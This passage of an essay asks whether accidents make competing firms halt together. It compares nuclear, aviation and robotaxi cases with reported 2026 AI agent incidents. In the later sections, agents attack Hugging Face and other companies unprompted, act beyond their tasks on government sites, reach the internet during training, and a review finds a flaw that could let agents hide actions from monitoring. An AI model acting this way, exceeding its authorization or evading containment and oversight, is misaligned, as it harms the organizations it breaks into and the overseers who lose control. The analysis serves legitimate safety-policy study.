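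This comparison has a serious weakness because reactors take many years to build. A reactor that began operating in 1986 was decided on in the 1970s, so the sharp drop in 1986 must partly reflect orders that companies had stopped placing long before Chernobyl. That may be why Makarin and colleagues find that American growth stopped after Chernobyl, while Csereklyei, who counts construction starts, finds that only Three Mile Island had an effect there.

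Makarin and colleagues also found that democracies that built fewer new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and that these older reactors had more accidents. A halt in AI training could similarly leave people relying for longer on older models with known faults.

### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, led to meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima. The main nuclear countries responded to the same disaster in very different ways.

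| Country | What it halted | For how long | Position since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 8 GW of older reactors at once, the rest in stages | Permanently | No reactors since April 2023 |
| Japan | Every reactor, by May 2012 | Two ran for about a year from July 2012; the first lasting restart was in August 2015 | 14 restarted by the end of 2025 |
| China | Approval of new reactors | March 2011 to October 2012 | 64 usable reactors and 37 under construction in 2026 |
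| Russia | No reactor | – | A leading exporter of reactors |

Germany had planned a phase-out in 2000 and then extended its reactors' lives shortly before Fukushima, so its decision to phase out nuclear power after the accident restored an earlier policy. Csereklyei considers it debatable how much of that decision was strategic and how much was due to an approaching election. In the United States, support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, according to Gallup polls that Makarin and colleagues cite, but the government ordered no phase-out.

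Japan's halt was the most complete. Before the accident, its 54 reactors produced more than a quarter of its electricity. It could switch them all off because it could import more gas and coal, at great expense. But over the years, the cost of the fuel became harder to ignore and the memory of the accident faded. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that Japan is still restarting reactors.

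China's halt set its nuclear programme back the least. It stopped approving new reactors for about 19 months but mostly kept building those it had already begun. In 2011 it had 13 reactors in operation. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, now counts 64, as bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports. The article adds that Asian nuclear output was about two and a half times as high in 2025 as in 2012, but this comparison exaggerates the growth because almost all of Japan's reactors were shut down in 2012.

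The world as a whole did not turn away from nuclear power, and it generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2025. IAEA data cited by GRS, a German nuclear safety organization, put the number of working reactors at 415, while the World Nuclear Industry Status Report's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026) put it at 404 at the start of 2026.

New construction, however, has shifted to Chinese and Russian designs, which account for 94% of the reactors begun over the past decade, according to the IEA. Companies started building ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts a second start in Russia.

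Most of China's reactors are in China, so the 94% is not a share of exports. Russia sells far more reactors abroad than China does. Its state company Rosatom built 19 reactors in other countries over the past decade, according to Chinascope, while Pakistan is the only foreign country where China's main export design is running. About 78 GW of nuclear capacity was under construction worldwide at the latest IEA count, half of it in China. Russian reactors in Egypt and Türkiye alone make up about a quarter of the capacity under construction outside China.

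### Whether the countries that stopped paid for it

Democracies had about four-fifths of the world's reactors in 1985, but many of them then became frightened and stopped building, and two less frightened states now build nearly all new reactors. Fear probably contributed to this apparent selection against stopping, but it acted slowly and through higher costs. China's demand for electricity also grew enormously, and China builds cheaply. Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and cost about $2 billion each, while the estimate for two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. They attribute much of the cost in democracies to rules that change while a plant is being built.

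The history also does not support premise 4 of the selection argument, that differences in willingness to stop persist. In the clearest case, Chernobyl and the political upheaval that followed halted Russia's nuclear expansion in the late 1980s, yet Russia went on to lead the export market. Finland stopped and resumed, and Germany reversed its policy more than once. The advantage seems to go to whichever country is willing to build when customers want reactors, and this need not be the same country each time.

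Nor did business always pass from those that stopped to those that carried on, as premise 3 requires. When Germany closed a reactor, its customers bought electricity from other German power stations or from neighboring countries, not from China, and Germans bore most of the cost. One estimate, cited by Makarin and colleagues, puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, largely from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel. The premise fits reactor manufacturing better. A company that builds nothing at home for 30 years loses its experienced workers and suppliers, and foreign customers go elsewhere.

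### How far the comparison with AI goes

The accidents led operators to cooperate on common safety practices, even across the Cold War divide, but they also divided states over whether to build nuclear plants at all. The operators' cooperation is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI companies will share information about failures and inspect each other's work. A disaster at one AI company could bring public anger and strict laws down on all of them, so they too might come to see that they depend on each other's safety.

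In 1979 most American power companies had a regional monopoly. An operator that spent more on safety, or shut a reactor for repairs, did not lose customers to another operator. AI companies compete for the same customers, and information that would help a rival avoid an accident might also help it build a better product. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) says its members kept sharing information after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, but by then they had been doing so for years and could not easily get insurance without INPO membership.

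The second effect is the bigger problem for the objection, and the nuclear comparison may understate it. A country that stopped building reactors could burn coal or gas for electricity, but one that stopped training advanced AI would have no comparable substitute for what the most capable models can do. China could pause reactor approvals for 19 months and lose almost nothing, since a reactor takes years to build and runs for decades. AI developers can release several generations of models in 19 months.

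States that gave up nuclear power could keep their nuclear weapons or the protection of an ally that had them, and military programs continued through all three accidents. Civilian and military AI would be much harder to separate, because the same model can write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. A government that halted its AI companies would therefore also give up some military strength.

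A reactor accident does most of its damage in one region, so distant countries could reasonably decide that it was not their problem. An AI system that escaped human control might threaten every country equally, which would give governments a stronger shared reason to stop than they had after Chernobyl, if they believed they were at risk.

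## What crashes did to aircraft makers and driverless-car firms

Nuclear plant operators mostly had their own regional customers. Aircraft makers and driverless-car firms compete directly, so they show more clearly what happens to a company that halts after an accident.

In both industries, a rival often gained when a company halted, as the selection argument predicts, but this can happen for two reasons. The rival may run the same risk and carry on because it is less alarmed. Or it may be an "unimplicated rival", a company whose product doesn't have the fault and which therefore has no good reason to halt. If customers leave a dangerous product for a safe one, the market is selecting against dangerous products rather than against companies willing to stop.

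In the earlier condition for a halt, d + s + e > T, the least alarmed company has an unusually high threshold T, while a rival not implicated in the accident has a very negative e, and justifiably so. The two look alike at first because both carry on and insist that the accident has nothing to do with them, and telling them apart often takes a long investigation.

### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner that had left Los Angeles three minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying outside the controlled airways, so their pilots had to see and avoid each other. Controllers had refused to let the TWA crew climb to 21,000 feet because the United plane was there. The TWA crew then got permission to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which took them to 21,000 feet anyway.

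No airline stopped flying. The fault lay in a system that all the airlines used, so passengers could not switch to an unaffected rival. An airline that kept to the controlled airways would have flown longer routes than its competitors and been only partly protected, because a plane flying without a controller could still have hit one of its planes.

Congress paid for more radar and controllers. In August 1958 it created the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), now the Federal Aviation Administration, to manage civil and military air traffic together. By then two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, had killed about 60 people.

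The episode partly supports the objection, because shared alarm led to rules that bound every airline, and none lost business by being careful. But this took two years and three collisions, and the airlines did not have to give up anything that made them money.

### The Comet

The British company de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which began carrying passengers in May 1952. On January 10, 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline, BOAC, voluntarily grounded its Comets. Engineers made dozens of changes to address possible causes, and flights resumed on March 23, although nobody knew what had caused the crash. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

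Government scientists then put a Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open. Repeated pressure had weakened the metal around its windows and hatches. The findings became public, so every aircraft maker could use them. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, later recalled that people from Boeing and Douglas admitted the same thing would have happened to them without those findings.

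A redesigned Comet entered service across the Atlantic in October 1958, about three weeks before Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707. But the 707 was faster and carried about twice as many people. Boeing built roughly 1,000 of the 707 and its shorter version, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s. De Havilland built just over 100 Comets of all kinds.

De Havilland lost the market to Boeing and Douglas, which were no less alarmed. Neither company had a jet airliner in service in 1954, so they had nothing to halt. They might also have won without the grounding, since the first Comets had only about 40 seats. The Comet case therefore doesn't show whether shared alarm would end the competitive penalty for stopping.

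The share formula leaves out a disadvantage of stopping. When a company halts, finds the fault and publishes it, its rivals avoid the same mistake without having to investigate it themselves. An AI developer that shut down a model and explained what had gone wrong would help its competitors in a similar way.

BOAC's first halt also shows that a company can be frightened enough to stop and still resume too soon. The airline ended the halt before anyone had found the cause of the first crash, and the second crash followed.

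### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software that Boeing had added had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated internally that the flaw could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The public did not see the estimate for another year.

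On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The next day, the FAA told foreign regulators in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had no data on which to act. It counted 387 of the planes worldwide, 74 of them registered in the United States.

China grounded its 96 planes that same day. A senior Chinese regulator said the Americans "have had difficulty making a decision, so we took the lead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019).

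| Regulator | Stopped flights | Lifted the ban |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2021; passenger flights resumed in January 2023 |
| Indonesia | March 11 | December 2021 |
| European Union | March 12 | January 2021 |
| India | March 12 | August 2021 |
| Canada | March 13, in the morning | January 2021 |
| United States | March 13, a few hours later | November 18, 2020 |

European and American regulators differed partly in how much proof they wanted. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019) suspended flights because "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". The FAA waited for signs that the causes were similar, which it got on March 13 from the wreckage and satellite tracking of the flight.

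Regulators also watched each other, like the rioters in Granovetter's model. On the morning of March 12, some European regulators were still defending the American decision to keep the plane flying, but by evening they had grounded it. India first required more experienced pilots, then grounded the plane the same night. Canada's transport minister said on March 12 that the planes would keep flying, then banned them the next day. By March 18, all 387 were grounded.

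This is the strongest evidence for the objection so far, since even the holdouts stopped within three days of the second crash. But the first crash killed more people and led to no groundings. Alarm spread only after the second made it hard to blame bad luck or bad pilots.

The United States was the last major country to ground the 737 MAX and the first to let it fly again, with the FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020). The least cautious company did the same in the earlier example of fading fear, but here resuming first did little damage. Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX* describes how other regulators checked the FAA's work for themselves before lifting their own bans, and until they did, American airlines could not fly the plane to those countries. American and Chinese airlines also compete on few routes. China may have had reasons besides safety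 for grounding the plane first, since it was developing a competitor.

The aircraft makers were much more exposed to competition. According to AIN's *Boeing’s 2019 Deliveries Shrink to Less than Half of 2018 Tally* (2020), Boeing's deliveries fell by 426 planes in 2019, the year of the grounding, while deliveries by its rival Airbus rose by 8%. The 2020 figures come from Johnson, writing for Reuters.

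| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing deliveries | 806 | 380 | 157 |
| Airbus deliveries | about 800 | 863 | 566 |
| Boeing's share of the two | 50% | 31% | 22% |

The pandemic and faults in another Boeing model account for much of the fall in 2020, so 2019 is the better guide. Boeing's share collapsed in 2019, but Airbus delivered only about 63 more planes than in 2018. Even if the grounding caused all of those extra deliveries, they replaced just 15% of what Boeing failed to deliver. The Conversation's *Airbus again becomes the world’s leading aircraft manufacturer* reports that Airbus's commercial director said Boeing's troubles did not help the company, which could not deliver to new customers for four years. The share formula's assumption that lost business mostly disappears was therefore fairly accurate here, at least in the first year. An AI developer with spare computers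 could take on a rival's customers much faster.

Boeing also regained some of the lost orders. Cancellations of the MAX exceeded new orders by 665 over 2019 and 2020, but Boeing won about 1,800 net orders over the following three years.

The crashes did not implicate Boeing's rival Airbus, whose planes did not use Boeing's software. Boeing was the least alarmed manufacturer, and its chief executive called President Trump to argue that the MAX was safe. Time reports that the company later recommended a temporary grounding while still expressing "full confidence" in the plane. Boeing lost market share because regulators overruled it, which is nearly the opposite of a company losing ground because it chose to stop.

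Competition did contribute to the danger, though. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) describes how Boeing cut costs and protected the MAX's schedule to compete with a new Airbus model. The haste benefited Boeing for a while, and investors punished the company only after 346 people had died.

### Why groundings are nearly universal

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX by legal order, so it did not need to persuade American airlines to share its alarm. Under *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), an airline that flew a MAX could lose its operating certificate, and the pilot could lose his license or be fined up to $1,466 per flight. The order took effect at once, and planes already in the air could land but not take off again. It also covered foreign airlines in American territory, so those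 from countries that had not grounded the MAX still could not use it to fly passengers to the United States.

The order covered only two versions of one model. The 387 planes made up less than 2% of the world's airliners, and airlines could replace some of their flights with other aircraft. Southwest had more of them than any other American airline, but they were only 34 of its roughly 750 planes. Passengers could see which plane they were boarding and refuse to get on, so an airline that kept flying the MAX might have lost customers.

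The danger in the September 11, 2001 attacks, unlike in the MAX crashes, was not limited to one aircraft model. The FAA ordered every civilian plane in the country to land, so no airline could gain by continuing to fly. But people could not manage for long without air travel, and airlines began flying again two days later. People could manage without the MAX for a long time, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

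Shutting down one faulty AI model while its rivals stay available would be like grounding the 737 MAX. Stopping all frontier development would be more like closing the airspace, and the objection holds only if that halt lasts. Excluding foreign products also helps less with AI than with aircraft. A government might keep a foreign model out of its market, but the developer could still train the next one. People also cannot protect themselves from AI by refusing to use it.

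### How crashes affect rivals' share prices

Economists have looked for shared alarm in stock markets. If a crash makes people afraid of flying, or makes investors expect higher insurance costs and stricter rules, every airline should lose value (the contagion effect). If passengers only switch airlines, rivals should gain (the competitive effect).

A crash can hurt rival airlines or help them. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that airlines sharing more routes with the one that crashed did better than those sharing fewer, but that crashes also harmed other airlines generally. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals lose value after crashes with many deaths and gain value after crashes with few.

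The competitive effect is clear among aircraft manufacturers. Cró and colleagues studied eight incidents involving Boeing planes in the first half of 2024, none of which killed anyone. Boeing's shares fell, while those of Airbus and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer rose. Airline shares as a group did not change significantly, but airlines with many Boeing planes lost value.

These findings fit the objection's claim that a bad enough accident alarms everyone, and they suggest that near misses mostly benefit rivals. But a fall in an airline's share price shows that investors expect lower profits, not that the airline has stopped flying. Lower expected profits could make a weak company more reluctant to halt.

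Investors punish dangerous products even without a regulator. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the plane's soundness. Regulation and lawsuits did not seem to account for all of the loss. This pressure favors safer companies over careless ones, but only if people can tell which company was at fault.

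### Uber's fatal crash

Driverless-car crashes are closer to the AI accidents that the objection describes, because software makes the decisions and several companies were racing to sell it. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The next day Uber stopped its tests in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Fonseca, 2018, *Uber suspends self-driving car tests after first fatal pedestrian crash*).

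Some rivals stopped testing too. The chipmaker Nvidia suspended its road tests worldwide, although the Uber car did not use its driving system, according to Smith (2018) in *NVIDIA Pauses Self-Driving Vehicle Testing*. Toyota suspended tests on American public roads but continued them in Japan. Its reason, according to Gardner Web's *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars*, was the emotional well-being of its test drivers, which suggests that Toyota was not worried about its own software. The startup nuTonomy briefly stopped testing in Boston at the city's request.

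Ford and General Motors carried on unchanged. BMW also said the crash would not affect its project, according to AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018). The next week, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, announced that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet, according to The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*.

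The public was more uniformly alarmed than the companies. An American Automobile Association survey that spring found that 73% of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. But these drivers were not yet customers, so they had no product to stop buying. Korosec (2018), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*, reported that the governor, who had courted the industry, suspended only Uber's tests.

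The companies that halted voluntarily gave up little, because they were testing cars, not selling rides. Nvidia's share price fell 7.8% on the day its halt became known, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018). But technology shares fell generally that day, so the drop is poor evidence of a penalty for stopping.

Waymo's chief executive said that its cars could have handled the situation in Tempe. At the time, this could have been sound judgment or the overconfidence of a company that did not want to stop, but the evidence favored Waymo. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but differences in counting are unlikely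 to explain so large a gap.

Federal investigators published their findings 20 months after the crash. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Most of these problems were specific to Uber, so Waymo does look like a rival that the crash didn't implicate. But Waymo had decided to carry on long before anyone could be sure of that.

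Uber closed its Arizona program in May 2018 and dismissed 300 test drivers there (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). It resumed limited tests elsewhere that December. Two years later it handed its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the unit was losing a lot of money, and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business. The crash probably hastened Uber's exit, but it was not the only cause.

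Carrying on did not guarantee success either. In 2022, Ford shut down the self-driving company it funded, largely because profits were too far away. General Motors kept going until one of its own cars had a serious accident.

### Cruise loses its permits

General Motors owned Cruise, which in 2023 was competing with Waymo to sell driverless rides in San Francisco. On October 2 that year, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

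California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. State officials said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown them the part of the accident video in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise disputed the claim about the video. Two days later it stopped its driverless cars everywhere else. It recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the accident.

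Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with human drivers. But that December General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Waymo had kept its permits and had been expanding all along.

Cruise clearly lost its position because of the halt, and Waymo gained some of what Cruise lost, which fits premises 2 and 3 of the selection argument. But Cruise had not shown unusual willingness to stop. It halted in California because the state forced it to, and it had been expanding fast despite complaints from the city's fire department that its cars got in the way. If regulators had stopped every driverless car, Cruise might have kept its competitive position, but the public would also have lost the safer service. The penalized company had caused harm and concealed part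 of it, so the penalty should encourage others to be careful and honest.

### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

By March 2026, Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, ten times as many as in May 2024 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). In September it completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, a record for the state, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

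Waymo has also had accidents. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars because of software that let them hit gates and chains, and in January 2026 one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Two federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses. Still, a study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If that is roughly right, the safer company gained, so Waymo's success supports neither the selection argument nor the objection.

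Tesla is much further behind. It began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. A reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a drive that usually takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes by November 2026, most at very low speed, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

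The available crash data are too limited to establish Tesla as an example of a less careful company that the market failed to reward. Its cars had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles up to November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles (Jacobs, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*). Waymo's figure was one every 98,600 miles (Jacobs, *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*). But with only nine crashes, the 95% margin of error for Tesla's rate runs from about one every 29,000 miles to one every 120,000, which includes Waymo's rate. Tesla's monitors may also have prevented some crashes, making its software look better than it was. Tesla long withheld details of its crashes as confidential, so outsiders could not easily tell how many were its fault.

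Secrecy of this kind would matter most if Waymo discovered a dangerous flaw and took its cars off the road. If Tesla kept operating, nobody outside the company could tell whether it did so because its cars didn't have the flaw or because it was less alarmed. Tesla could replace few of Waymo's rides at first, just as Airbus could replace few of Boeing's planes, but it would have a strong reason to build more cars while Waymo's stood idle.

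## Which AI developers halted after the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI developers had a series of accidents of their own with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents got onto the internet during training or testing, and some broke into other organizations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by halting part of their work. These halts test the objection directly because it is about AI developers, though neither company switched off a widely used product.

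### The incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and helped investigate the attack, found that about 700 agents took part. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents were running without their usual safety restrictions because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain them.

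Other developers then disclosed that their models had also broken into real companies during security tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On July 30 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. On August 5 it emerged that Meta's Muse model had hacked another company. On September 18 Google said that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

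Google's intrusions came before the attack on Hugging Face, but Google disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Like the hidden Soviet reactor accidents, the intrusions could not alarm rivals before then.

On September 25, OpenAI said that agents searching US government websites over the summer had done things nobody asked them to do. In one case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Also in September, a model in training gained limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

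The known damage was small compared with a reactor meltdown or an air crash, so people had to infer the larger danger, which is Gwern's point about warning shots. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

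### What each developer halted

| Developer | What it halted | When | What continued | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running its best models in research where they could execute code or reach the internet | From July, lifted case by case | Research that met new controls | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Other research and products | The attack, and signs that its next model was a dangerously good hacker |
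| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs and products | The same |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Products | A model in training reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September, still cited as held back on November 18 | Earlier models | The model's unauthorized behavior |
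| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced August 31 | Other training and products | Its own models' unauthorized actions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to at least January | Smaller research and products | Better security and alignment, not an incident |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | On hold as of November 30 | Models already released | To get better at detecting misuse |
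| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Disclosed in mid-September | Earlier models | Safety and security |
| Google, xAI and the leading Chinese developers | No halt publicly known | – | Development and releases | – |

### OpenAI

OpenAI halted more often than any other developer, and it also had the most serious incident. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, describes a smaller halt earlier that summer. OpenAI had given some employees a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI cut off access and used what it had learned to write new tests. This halt is publicly known only because OpenAI wrote about it.

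After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones.

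OpenAI attributed these halts to the attack and to preliminary evidence that the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical, the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. The attack doesn't explain the whole response, because OpenAI might have slowed down for Astra anyway.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development*, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." In its later *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted the large run on August 28. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3.

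In 2025 OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, until strong safeguards were in place. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this promise in a letter that asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs until they could meet a new security standard, but other work on Astra continued. This may count as keeping the promise, since a paused job could resume only once OpenAI thought its safeguards were strong enough, though OpenAI both set the standard and decided when the jobs met it.

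The September pause was more extensive and has ended. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. Some reports connected the pause to the incidents on government websites because OpenAI had disclosed them only hours earlier, but OpenAI attributed it to the model that had gained internet access during training.

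During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection, and OpenAI fixed them. On October 1, eleven days after the pause began, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains these models without live internet access.

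OpenAI had thus made its systems harder to escape from, but it did not claim to have removed its agents' tendency to attempt forbidden actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and relies heavily on containment during training. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

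News outlets did not report that OpenAI had resumed training until the company published a post on October 23. A competitor that relied on OpenAI's public statements could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still halted. If that competitor had halted in response, it would have stayed halted while OpenAI trained. Companies cannot easily coordinate a halt if they learn three weeks late that a rival has resumed.

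OpenAI's longest halt affected a model that the public had never used. In late September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Reuters. On November 18, about seven weeks later, OpenAI was still citing the model as one it had held back. The company gave up potential sales but may have kept using the model in research.

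### Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its first halt at the end of August. It had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its Claude models took unauthorized actions in security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The halt covered reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practices) that Anthropic considered higher-risk. Anthropic also temporarily stopped outside testing of its models' hacking ability. It had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all, so its concern about security predated the July incidents.

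On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would wait at least six weeks, from November to January, to start pretraining its next model, the most expensive stage of building one. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

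Amodei said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he said neither a security incident nor a credible worry about one had caused the delay.

If he is right, the delay is not a direct response to an accident. But in September he had said that two things convinced him AI development had to slow down, the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. An accident at a rival could have changed Anthropic's general view of the danger without being the immediate reason for the delay two months later.

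Anthropic's delay in November is evidence against the simplest form of the selection argument. Competition had weakened the company's February policy, which did not require it to wait in a close race. Anthropic delayed alone anyway, although Amodei thought the leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

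Skeptics can point out that Anthropic gave up no existing revenue. It could afford to wait, having listed its shares on November 19 and raised about $81 billion. It had also just released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. With two new models already on the market, it would lose less by holding back the next one.

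Anthropic also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. This halt is very short, but it applies to every such model, whether or not anyone is alarmed at the time.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed the release of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He did not tie the delay specifically to the July incidents.

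Google is the most important apparent holdout, because its own model had hacked three companies. It is not publicly known to have halted any training in response. It might have fixed its testing procedures and reasonably concluded that this was enough, or it might have stopped some work without telling anyone, as OpenAI did when it halted use of its long-running model.

Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have halted. xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 9to5Mac reported, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on August 21, according to Bloomberg. Both releases came while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. The two companies may have paused other work, but neither seems to have been alarmed enough to hold back a product.

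Chinese developers could see the incidents as an American problem, since those listed by KTVU involved only American models. Google and Meta did not publicly halt training even though their own models had broken into other companies, so having an accident of its own was not enough to make a developer publicly stop.

### What people in the industry said they would do

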